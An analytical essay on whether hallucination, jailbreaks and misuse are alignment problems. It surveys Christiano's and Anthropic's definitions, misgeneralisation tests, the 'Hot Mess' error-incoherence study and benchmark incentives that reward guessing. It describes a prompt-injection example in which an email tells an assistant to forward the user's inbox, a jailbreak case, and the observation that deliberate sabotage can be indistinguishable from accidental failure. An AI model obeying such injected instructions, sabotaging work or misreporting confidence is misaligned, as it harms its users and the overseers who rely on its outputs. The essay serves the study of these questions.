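# Are hallucination, jailbreaks and misuse alignment problems?

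## What alignment has meant, and the three failures in dispute

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. The term predates modern chatbots, but around 2021 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, began applying it to language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. They considered a model misaligned if it made things up, insulted people or explained how to hurt them. Researchers now dispute whether three failures are alignment problems: models confidently state falsehoods (hallucination), users talk them out of their rules (jailbreaks), and they help people do harm (misuse). Some classify hallucination as a capability problem, jailbreaks as a security problem and misuse as a governance problem. Whether they are right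 depends partly on what happens inside the models and partly on which of two different meanings "alignment" is given.

### How a chatbot is made

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, divides the building of a chatbot into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, and a text model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text plausibly, which is a different skill from answering people. When OpenAI researchers asked their base model GPT-3, in French, for a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with three more story assignments.

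Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the method standard with the recipe used for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Finally, they adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained in the imitation stage. The reward tracks what the contractors liked, which matches what is true or safe only as far as they could tell.

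The developer then puts the model into a product, often with extra components such as filters that block harmful requests or answers regardless of what the model has learned.

### The failures

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

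A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break rules its developer trained into it. For example, a teenager asks a chatbot how to make a firework at home, the chatbot declines, and the teenager reworks the request until the chatbot complies.

In prompt injection, a third party, rather than the user, hides instructions in material the model processes to make it act against its user. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's e-mail, and one of the messages tells the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. Most discussions cover prompt injection together with jailbreaks, since both involve an adversary who writes text for the model to read.

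Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a system that did what the person asked. For example, a swindler asks for a polite letter from a "bank" about a late payment, gets one, and sends it to a few thousand pensioners. Bengio and colleagues count scams, fraud and blackmail among the well-documented uses of AI-generated content, though they find little systematic data on how common they are.

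| Failure | Who gives the instruction | Whose wishes the outcome goes against | Who suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The user, with an ordinary question | The user's and the developer's alike | The user, and anyone who relies on the answer |
| Jailbreak | The user, against the developer's rules | The developer's | Depends on the request: outsiders, the user, or nobody |
| Prompt injection | A third party, through material the model reads | The user's | Usually the user |
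| Misuse | The user | Often nobody's within the conversation; the developer's, if its terms forbid the use | People outside the conversation |

A single episode can belong in two rows. If the swindler needs a jailbreak to get the letter, the episode is a jailbreak because he got around the model's rule, and misuse because of what he did with the letter. Much misuse needs no jailbreak, because a polite letter about a late payment looks like ordinary office work. A tester who jailbreaks a model to report the weakness is not misusing it.

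### Alignment as a claim about motives

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He had in mind a human assistant who makes every effort for an employer. Such an assistant remains aligned even after misreading an instruction, failing to foresee a side effect or knowing too little about the employer's tastes. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks the employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges. The assistant made a mistake but was aligned, because it was trying to get what the employer wanted. Telling it about the oranges would make it a better assistant without changing its alignment.

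Christiano granted that a wider definition was defensible, but he preferred the narrow one because the wider one includes problems that he thought were much less urgent and would probably need different techniques. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he called the narrow sense *intent alignment* and distinguished it from competence. He argued that competence might well improve with time, whereas the problem of intent would probably persist as systems grew more sophisticated. Later disputes rely heavily on this contrast, because if a failure is one of competence, ordinary progress may fix it and people worried about intent can leave it alone. Other researchers objected almost at once that moving a problem out of "alignment" also tends to make it a lower priority.

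One weakness of the definition, which Christiano himself pointed out, is that nobody knows quite what it means for a neural network to *try*. He thought it a mistake to infer a system's motives from its training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not try to maximise it. The narrow sense therefore depends on a fact that is hard to observe, and the definition gives no test for sorting real cases.

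The word "operator" is the other weak point. Christiano's operator, H, is one person, but a commercial chatbot has several principals (parties whose wishes it should serve): the developer that trained it, perhaps a business that built a product on it, and the user. When they disagree, "what H wants" is ambiguous until someone specifies who H is.

### Alignment as good behaviour

By contrast, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They chose these words because they are easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned system. They also thought a very broad definition would help with measurement, since an examiner could try anything on the model and see what goes wrong.

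The three words mostly describe the results an assistant should produce. At the most basic level, an "honest" assistant should give accurate information. It should also be calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and truthful about what it knows and can do. A "harmless" assistant should politely refuse to help someone build a bomb and ideally recognize a disguised request for the same help. Hallucination violates the honesty requirement as written. A successful jailbreak for bomb instructions violates the harmlessness requirement, as does much misuse.

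An appendix to the same paper is more careful than the slogan and closer to Christiano, and it already contains most of the distinctions needed to divide the broad sense of alignment. Askell and colleagues describe alignment as the overlap between the ways two agents rank possible outcomes. A footnote adds that even a maximally aligned agent can act against the other's desires because it holds a mistaken belief or cannot carry out what it intends, as in the example of the assistant and the apples. The appendix also says that helping one person can mean harming another, so an assistant that refuses to help with the bomb is to that extent unaligned with the person asking. Askell and colleagues did not choose the three criteria with security in mind, and separately wanted systems to be secure against "alteration or misuse".

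The InstructGPT paper applied the broad standard three months later. Ouyang and colleagues called the usual training objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They listed making up facts first among the symptoms. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On closed-domain tasks, the share of answers containing invented information fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. The researchers reported this as an improvement in truthfulness, which they counted as part of alignment.

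That result is the clearest early case of researchers treating hallucination as an alignment problem and reducing it with an alignment method. In a closed-domain task, such as writing a summary, the answer should contain only what is in the text supplied, so an invention looks as much like a failure to follow instructions as a lack of knowledge. By contrast, the answer to a question about a stranger's dissertation may be nowhere in what the model learned. Ouyang and colleagues also tested general questions, using TruthfulQA, and found gains there, though their smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The largest still made odd mistakes, such as suggesting several reasons why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

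"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" measured truthfulness, or whether a model's statements were correct, instead of honesty. The paper acknowledges that measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's output with what it "believes", and that there was no clear way to read beliefs out of a black box. The substitution was reasonable in 2022, but it means that the paper's well-known improvement was in accuracy, and a system aligned in Christiano's sense could still make honest mistakes.

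The two senses of alignment conflicted over harm in InstructGPT. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The resulting model followed users' instructions even where that could do harm, which its makers called perhaps its greatest limitation. When asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. That is better alignment if the model is meant to do what its user wants, but worse by the standard of harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues concluded more generally that models which follow intentions better are also easier to misuse.

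The broad sense still spread quickly, though the people who used it hedged somewhat. A month after InstructGPT, Anthropic researchers wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that they had "pragmatically defined" an aligned assistant by the three criteria. They thought they had only begun to address honesty, and they worried that their techniques might align models only superficially. In a passage that Casper quotes in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Christiano worried that if companies present very cautious chatbots as alignment successes, people annoyed by the caution may come to think that alignment just means "making AI systems inoffensive".

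### Where the two senses part

The broad sense of alignment easily covers hallucination, jailbreaks and misuse. The narrow sense can exclude all three, but each exclusion needs its own argument, and some of those arguments are stronger than others.

The argument about hallucination is that the model was trying to answer and got it wrong, like the assistant with the apples. This holds only if the falsehood was a mistake. If a model's internal state marks an answer as false or as a guess, and the model asserts it anyway, the comparison with the assistant no longer applies.

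The argument against counting jailbreaks as alignment failures is that an adversary deceived the system or got past a defence, and that people of excellent character also fall for tricks. This argument is weaker if the model recognises what the user is after and goes along with it. Much also depends on whether H, the party whose wishes the model is meant to follow, is the user or the developer, because a jailbroken model typically does what its user wants and its developer forbade.

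Misuse is the easiest of the three to exclude if H is the user, since the system did what the user wanted and the bad intention was the user's. The narrow sense also implies that an intent-aligned model will help a swindler as readily as anyone else unless something else stops it.

Later usage has not settled on either sense. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. "Propensity" is closer to Christiano's sense, and "values" and "norms" are closer to Askell's. They add that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. But they separate problems that InstructGPT's makers had grouped together. They list hallucinations among the current limits of AI systems' abilities, and they put malicious use in a different risk category from malfunctions.

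Classifying a failure as an alignment problem has practical consequences. In *What Is AI Safety?*, which discusses the neighbouring term "AI safety", the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries affect who works with whom, which research people take seriously and whom the public hears from as an expert.

The proposals to redraw the boundary of alignment come to this:

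- Hallucination belongs under capability, because the model is making errors and will make fewer as it gets better at knowing things and at judging what it does not know.
- Jailbreaks belong under security, because an attacker has beaten a defence, and engineers should handle that as they handle attacks on other software.
- Misuse belongs under governance, because the system did as it was told and the remedy lies in laws, monitoring and control over who gets access.

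Each proposal makes a claim about how language models fail, which evidence can support or undermine. Each also reclassifies a problem so that it no longer counts as an alignment problem. The question is whether the evidence supports these reclassifications, and whether alignment came to look closer to solved because researchers had made progress on it or because they had reclassified its most visible failures.

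## Tests for telling an alignment failure from another kind

People who argue about whether a failure is an alignment failure tend to use one of six tests, often without saying which. They ask whether the system was trying, whether it could have done better, whether its goal or its skill failed in a new situation, whose wishes it went against, whether someone worked to cause the failure, or what kind of fix works. People using different tests can agree on every fact of a case and still classify it differently.

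### Was it trying?

The motive test uses Christiano's narrow definition of alignment. A failure is an alignment failure if the system was not trying to do what its operator wanted, and a competence failure if it tried and fell short. An assistant who tries to buy the fruit its employer wants, but buys apples instead of oranges, is therefore still aligned. Christiano adds that if an assistant cannot recognise its employer or communicate with him, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned.

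When a human assistant gets the oranges wrong, we can ask him why, or mention it and see what he brings home next week. The evidence is weaker with a language model, because the training we suspect also shaped what the model says about its motives.

### Could it have done better?

OpenAI researchers tried to avoid this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. The paper says it is unclear whether such a model has intentions, but that it is natural to describe Codex as "trying" to continue the text rather than to help the user. An appendix turns that intuition into an elicitation test, which checks whether the model can do better in another context than it does in this one.

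The definition starts with capability. A model is *capable* of a task if it has the capacity for it, even a latent one. Either of two findings is enough to show this:

- Careful prompting, fine-tuning (extra training) on far less data than pre-training used, or some similar technique brings the ability out without adding a new one.
- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without this ability.

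A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Failing to draw an ability out of a model does not prove that the model lacks it.

The researchers then gave Codex programming problems with subtle bugs in the prompt, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. Codex wrote worse code after these prompts than after high-quality code, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped a little. The better results after clean prompts show that the model was capable of writing better code. The researchers did not demonstrate the other condition, that it could tell what the user wanted. They assumed, plausibly, that they could easily fine-tune the model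 to detect an instruction to write correct code.

The rival explanation is that unusual input impairs the model, so it cannot write good code after a buggy prompt. The researchers doubted this because the public code Codex was trained on contains many such bugs. The growing gap is probably better evidence, since a lack of skill should shrink as models improve, and the researchers were looking for problems that do not shrink.

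The test is broad, though. A model that gets a sum right only when told to work step by step seems to meet both conditions, but few people would call that misalignment.

### The wrong goal or the wrong skill?

Another test is whether a system stays competent in situations unlike its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a system can fail in such situations. In capability misgeneralisation, the system stops doing anything sensible, while in goal misgeneralisation it competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

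Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, opening a chest used up a key. The researchers rewarded an agent only for opening chests and trained it where chests outnumbered keys. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

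To make "pursues something" exact, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the agent's path, τ, through the new environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The agent formula, p_agent, adds up how likely the path would be if the system were pursuing each possible reward R, weighted by η(R), the prior plausibility of that reward. The device formula, p_device, does the same for mechanical rules d that involve no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is on average larger than p_device, so the path looks more like pursuit of the wrong reward than the result of a mechanical rule.

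Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond systems that learn from rewards. They added the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, in a sense of "capable" adapted from the Codex paper, so their test already includes the elicitation test. The model's behaviour must also look like good performance of some other task, but the model need not represent a goal internally.

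One of their agents showed both failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept collecting penalties, although it could see them. Getting stuck usually brings no penalty, so the competent failure was more harmful.

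Another case involves a language model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out an expression. When asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was.

The distinction matters because the same improvement can reduce one kind of failure and worsen the other. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, imagine a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions help it make fewer clumsy mistakes, but if the scoring is biased, they also make it better at achieving the wrong outcomes.

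It is less clear how far this carries over to chatbots. Langosco and colleagues chose games because in games one can separate understanding the environment from understanding the reward, and they say the two are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from correct examples. Shah and colleagues built most of their cases on purpose, so the cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens but are little evidence of how often.

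### Whose wishes?

The principal test is to check, separately for each party whose wishes count, whether the system did what that party wanted. The answer can be yes for some parties and no for others.

InstructGPT gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues offered this as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the designers wanted a helpful, truthful and harmless model but training on mostly innocuous questions taught it to be informative about everything. However, OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred this kind of answer. If so, the model learned what it was trained to do, and the fault is *goal misspecification*, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines as a training objective that does not accurately capture people's intentions or values. One of the InstructGPT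 researchers guessed that the contractors had been split, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

The user, meanwhile, got what he asked for. Anyone who calls the answer misaligned therefore has to say with whom.

### Did somebody work to cause it?

Under the adversary test, a failure counts as a security problem if it disappears in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make the system fail. People mostly apply this test through how they categorize failures, and the categories can be loose. For example, the Codex paper puts both criminals' use of the model and the insecure code it writes for honest programmers under "security implications".

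An adversary can also expose a fault the system already had. The sphere-visiting agent followed its partner whether the partner was right or wrong. With a good partner this looked like skill at finding spheres, and only a bad partner showed that the agent had learned to follow. The adversary test makes this look like an attack, although it is a clear case of a wrong goal under the test two sections back.

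### What fixes it?

The remedy test classifies a failure by what fixes it. A failure is a capability problem if more knowledge or skill fixes it, an alignment problem if changing the system's aims does, a security problem if a barrier does, and a governance problem if rules about who may use the system do. Engineers like the test because they can use it to decide who should handle a failure.

This test is also the weakest of the six, because most failures have several causes in a row and a fix that interrupts any of them will work. Suppose a bank has a cashier who steals, and it fits a lock that he cannot open. The thefts stop, but the cashier is still dishonest and may steal again if the bank moves him to a desk with no lock.

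A fix that works doesn't show whether the failure was one of alignment. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. More varied training data is the usual fix for brittle software, and here it largely corrected a wrong goal. For the buggy code, the OpenAI researchers proposed cleaning the training data, labelling it by quality, fine-tuning on bug-free code, and training on human feedback. These proposals range from routine data cleaning to the standard alignment method, and any of them might work.

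If making a system more capable makes a failure worse, as in the planning example from Ngo and colleagues, a lack of capability probably didn't cause it.

### The tests on three cases

Three cases that don't affect the larger dispute show how much the tests' results differ. The first is the assistant with the apples, and the second is the code that Codex wrote after buggy prompts. In the third, a caller convinces a bank clerk that he is a customer, and the clerk moves the customer's money.

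| Test | Apples for someone who prefers oranges | Buggy code after a buggy prompt | Clerk deceived by a caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Competence | Alignment, if Codex is "trying" to match the text before it | Competence |
| Elicitation | Alignment only if the assistant had a way to know about the oranges | Alignment | Alignment, if the clerk could have spotted the fraud and did not check |
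| Goal or capability misgeneralisation | Cannot tell from one purchase | Neither: the skill survives, and training rewarded continuing the text | Wrong goal, if he had learned to do whatever callers ask |
| Whose wishes | Against the employer's | Against the user's | Against the bank's and the customer's; the caller is content |
| Adversary | Not security | Not security | Security |
| Remedy | Capability: mention the oranges | Several would do | Capability or security: train the clerk, or require a call back |

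The apples example comes closest to agreement, but even then, someone who watches only the shopping can't tell an assistant that wants to please from one that just buys apples. Telling the assistant about the oranges would show which it is.

The clerk is hard to classify. He meant well, so by the motive test this was not an alignment failure. But if every caller he met in training was honest, doing what the caller asked always meant doing what the customer wanted, and he may have learned the wrong goal, much as the agent in CoinRun did. The episode was also a security failure, but calling it one doesn't settle whether he would do it again.

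Codex did what its training rewarded when it wrote the buggy code, but the user wanted something else. The tests differ less on how to classify this case than definitions of "alignment" do.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

The motive test would be more useful if motives left a measurable trace. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed one. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail the same way every time, and a muddled system should fail differently each time. So they put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

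error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. At 0, the model always makes the same mistake. The closer it is to 1, the more of the error comes from scatter.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error was scatter. Harder questions could have explained this, since they may take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts scattered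 more, at similar accuracy. They call the link with length their most robust finding.

Model size had no uniform effect on how consistent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent ones on the hardest. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging many answers from o4-mini cut variance in proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged.

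From this they concluded that advanced systems are more likely to fail like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They made an exception for badly chosen training objectives. On their account, bias arises when the model departs from its training objective or when that objective departs from what people intended. Because their tasks had clear right answers, they thought the second kind of bias hardly arose. Where it does arise, they worried that it would come to dominate as models improve.

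Critics objected to inferring a model's motives from how much its errors vary. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that bias from lack of ability is different from bias from lack of propensity. The errors of the well-meaning assistant who buys apples every Friday are all bias. He added that a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure, and that a very capable system with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent. A commenter writing as one of the researchers conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. A separate post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggested that the result on length could arise because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look justified. That would be a property of the questions, regardless of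 which model answers them.

For software repairs, error-incoherence also can't distinguish deliberate sabotage from accidental failure at the same rate. If a model's code passes a given check in a fraction *p* of runs, bias² is (1 − *p*)², variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is 1 − *p*. Error-incoherence is therefore *p*, the pass rate. A model that accidentally fails one run in ten scores 0.9, as would a model that deliberately sabotaged one run in ten.

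Scatter may also have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post, proposes a test to separate them by trying different remedies. If repeating the relevant instruction just before the model acts removes the failure, the model had lost track of the instruction. If giving the model a way to ask for more information removes it, the model had failed to look for that information. The post attributes any failure that remains after both remedies to the model's values. The author expected few such failures but had not run the test. It has the usual weakness that a reminder also works on people with weak scruples, so a failure that a reminder fixes may still come from the model's values.

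Separating scattered errors from repeated ones adds some evidence that the motive test lacked. Widely scattered errors count against a fixed wrong goal, while a repeated error could come from either ignorance or bad aims. The split also shows how the motive test and the elicitation test can give different results, because a model that usually gets a task right has shown that it can. If a bug appears in three runs out of thirty, it looks like an accident under the motive test, but it is misalignment under the Codex definition if the model could tell that the user wanted working code.

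## The case that hallucination is a competence failure

The argument for moving hallucination from alignment to capability has four steps:

1. A model gives false answers to questions whose answers it could not have learned.
2. Errors of this kind come from ignorance, and ignorance is no sign of bad aims.
3. More training data, bigger models and access to search make the errors rarer.
4. Hallucination is therefore a capability problem, and ordinary progress will shrink it.

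The second step relies on the motive test and the third on the remedy test. The first has a theorem behind it.

### Why a base model must make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 preprint with the example about the dissertation title, presents a theorem showing that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training data contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

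The proof has to show that a model will make mistakes if it does well at the goal of pre-training, which is to match the distribution of text that people write. It can't show that every model makes mistakes. A model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that only recites a training document, though neither of them matches that distribution.

Kalai and colleagues do this by turning writing into judging. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements and half are falsehoods drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to mark each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this quiz if we count it as marking "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If err_iiv is the share of the quiz it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the chance that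 a text it writes is false, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the quiz. If the model marks a falsehood as valid, it must be giving that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The quiz includes the falsehood with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the quiz. If the model marks a true statement as invalid, it has given that statement a low probability. All the low-probability statements together make up roughly the same share of the model's output as of real text. Few of them are true, so most of that share of the output is falsehoods.

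The two subtracted terms are usually small. |V| is the number of valid statements, and for most facts there are far more ways to be wrong than right. δ measures miscalibration in a weak sense. It is the gap between how often the statements the model gives a probability above the threshold occur in real text and how often they occur in the model's own output. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because while a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score.

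If a person's birthday is nowhere in the training data and the 365 dates are the only plausible answers, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date invalid. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%. The model's probabilities are reasonable, but when it writes an answer it picks a single date, and the reader sees "15 June" with no sign of how unlikely it is to be right.

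### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate a minimum error rate for base models on arbitrary facts like birthdays. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that her next catch is a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once indicates how many facts the training data missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

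The exact bound subtracts δ and two other corrections, one that shrinks as the training data grow and one that depends only on how many wrong answers are possible. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, these two corrections together lower the 20% by about one percentage point. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 20%, so the estimate is close to the best possible in this idealised setting.

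An earlier lower bound on hallucination, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, became trivial once the collection of text was large enough. *Innovation* (2026) explains how they closed this gap with an extra assumption about how often different facts appear. Under that assumption, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the probability of meeting a fact it has not seen, however large the collection. Collecting more text still helps by making that probability smaller.

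The theorem supports the first two steps well. It requires no assumption about the model's goals, and it explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong but often get obscure birthdays wrong.

### Errors without ignorance

Ignorance does not explain every hallucination. Models are known for inventing academic references, even though scholars list their publications on web pages, CVs and servers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that this case is awkward, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

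Counting letters is another example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It reads words in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. The competence account is strongest in cases like this, where the error has an ordinary cause and a more capable model does not make it.

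Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found errors that are harder to classify. They wrote biographical paragraphs that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist the paragraph described. Eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web search, had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% across 2,925 questions. The models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

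Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the tempting answer breaks some practical constraint. Such a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash round the corner. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%. They designed both tests to trap models, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

They call the fault "inference misalignment", meaning that the model follows a common association instead of giving the answer the prompt supports. That has nothing to do with motives, and Christiano would call it a mistake. But it starts to look like misalignment under the elicitation test from the Codex paper, because the model had the facts and could produce them when asked another way.

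### Why guessing survives post-training

The theorem applies to base models. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and the InstructGPT results showed that it can make models invent things less often. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models still guess so much fits the competence account much less well.

Developers choose between models partly by their scores on public benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, and answering would still have the higher expected score if it were only 1% sure.

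Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a 75% target, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which contradicts its formula.) The expected score for the model that is 60% sure is now 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain. Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the target.

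| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains factual errors.

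They then compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, though most people would rather ask GPT-5-mini.

Next, they told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. The two models therefore had about the same knowledge. The 56-point gap between their error rates in the first test came almost entirely from how readily they guessed, which the competence account does not explain.

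In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested four frontier models. The scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, GPT-5 49% and 44%, Grok 4 49% and 47%, and Claude Opus 4.5 37% and 30%. Only Opus 4.5 left a large share unanswered, about a third. They then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

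Telling the models about the penalty did not stop them from guessing too often, however. When the instructions set the penalty for a wrong answer at 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank. The models may have judged their own confidence badly, which would be a failure of competence, or training may have made guessing a habit that one line of instructions could not undo.

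The evidence that scoring causes hallucination is also indirect. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare them. OpenAI acknowledges in its plain-language summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The experiments show that the usual scoring penalizes a fix that works.

If the scoring account is even partly right, it describes goal misspecification. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, while the benchmarks score the last two equally. A model trained and selected on those benchmarks will tend to guess when unsure, which its developer says it does not want and its users don't want either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls the model that admits uncertainty "aligned". A failure of goals doesn't require an intent to harm,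 so a defender of the competence account can't settle the matter by replying that a model which learned to guess means no harm. The agent in CoinRun meant no harm when it ran past the coin, and its failure was still one of goals.

### Do the rates fall as models improve?

If hallucination came mainly from ignorance, it should fall steadily as models learn more. The best current check is AA-Omniscience, a recall test of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields from law to software engineering, tracked on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model failed to get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

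In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* noted that it admitted ignorance less often than its peers. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a software vendor's compilation, put its hallucination rate at 86%, against 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, which got only about 47% of the questions right. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but its figure for GPT-5.5 fits the leaderboard. Getting 57% of the questions right and 86% of the remainder wrong gives an index of 20, which is the published value.

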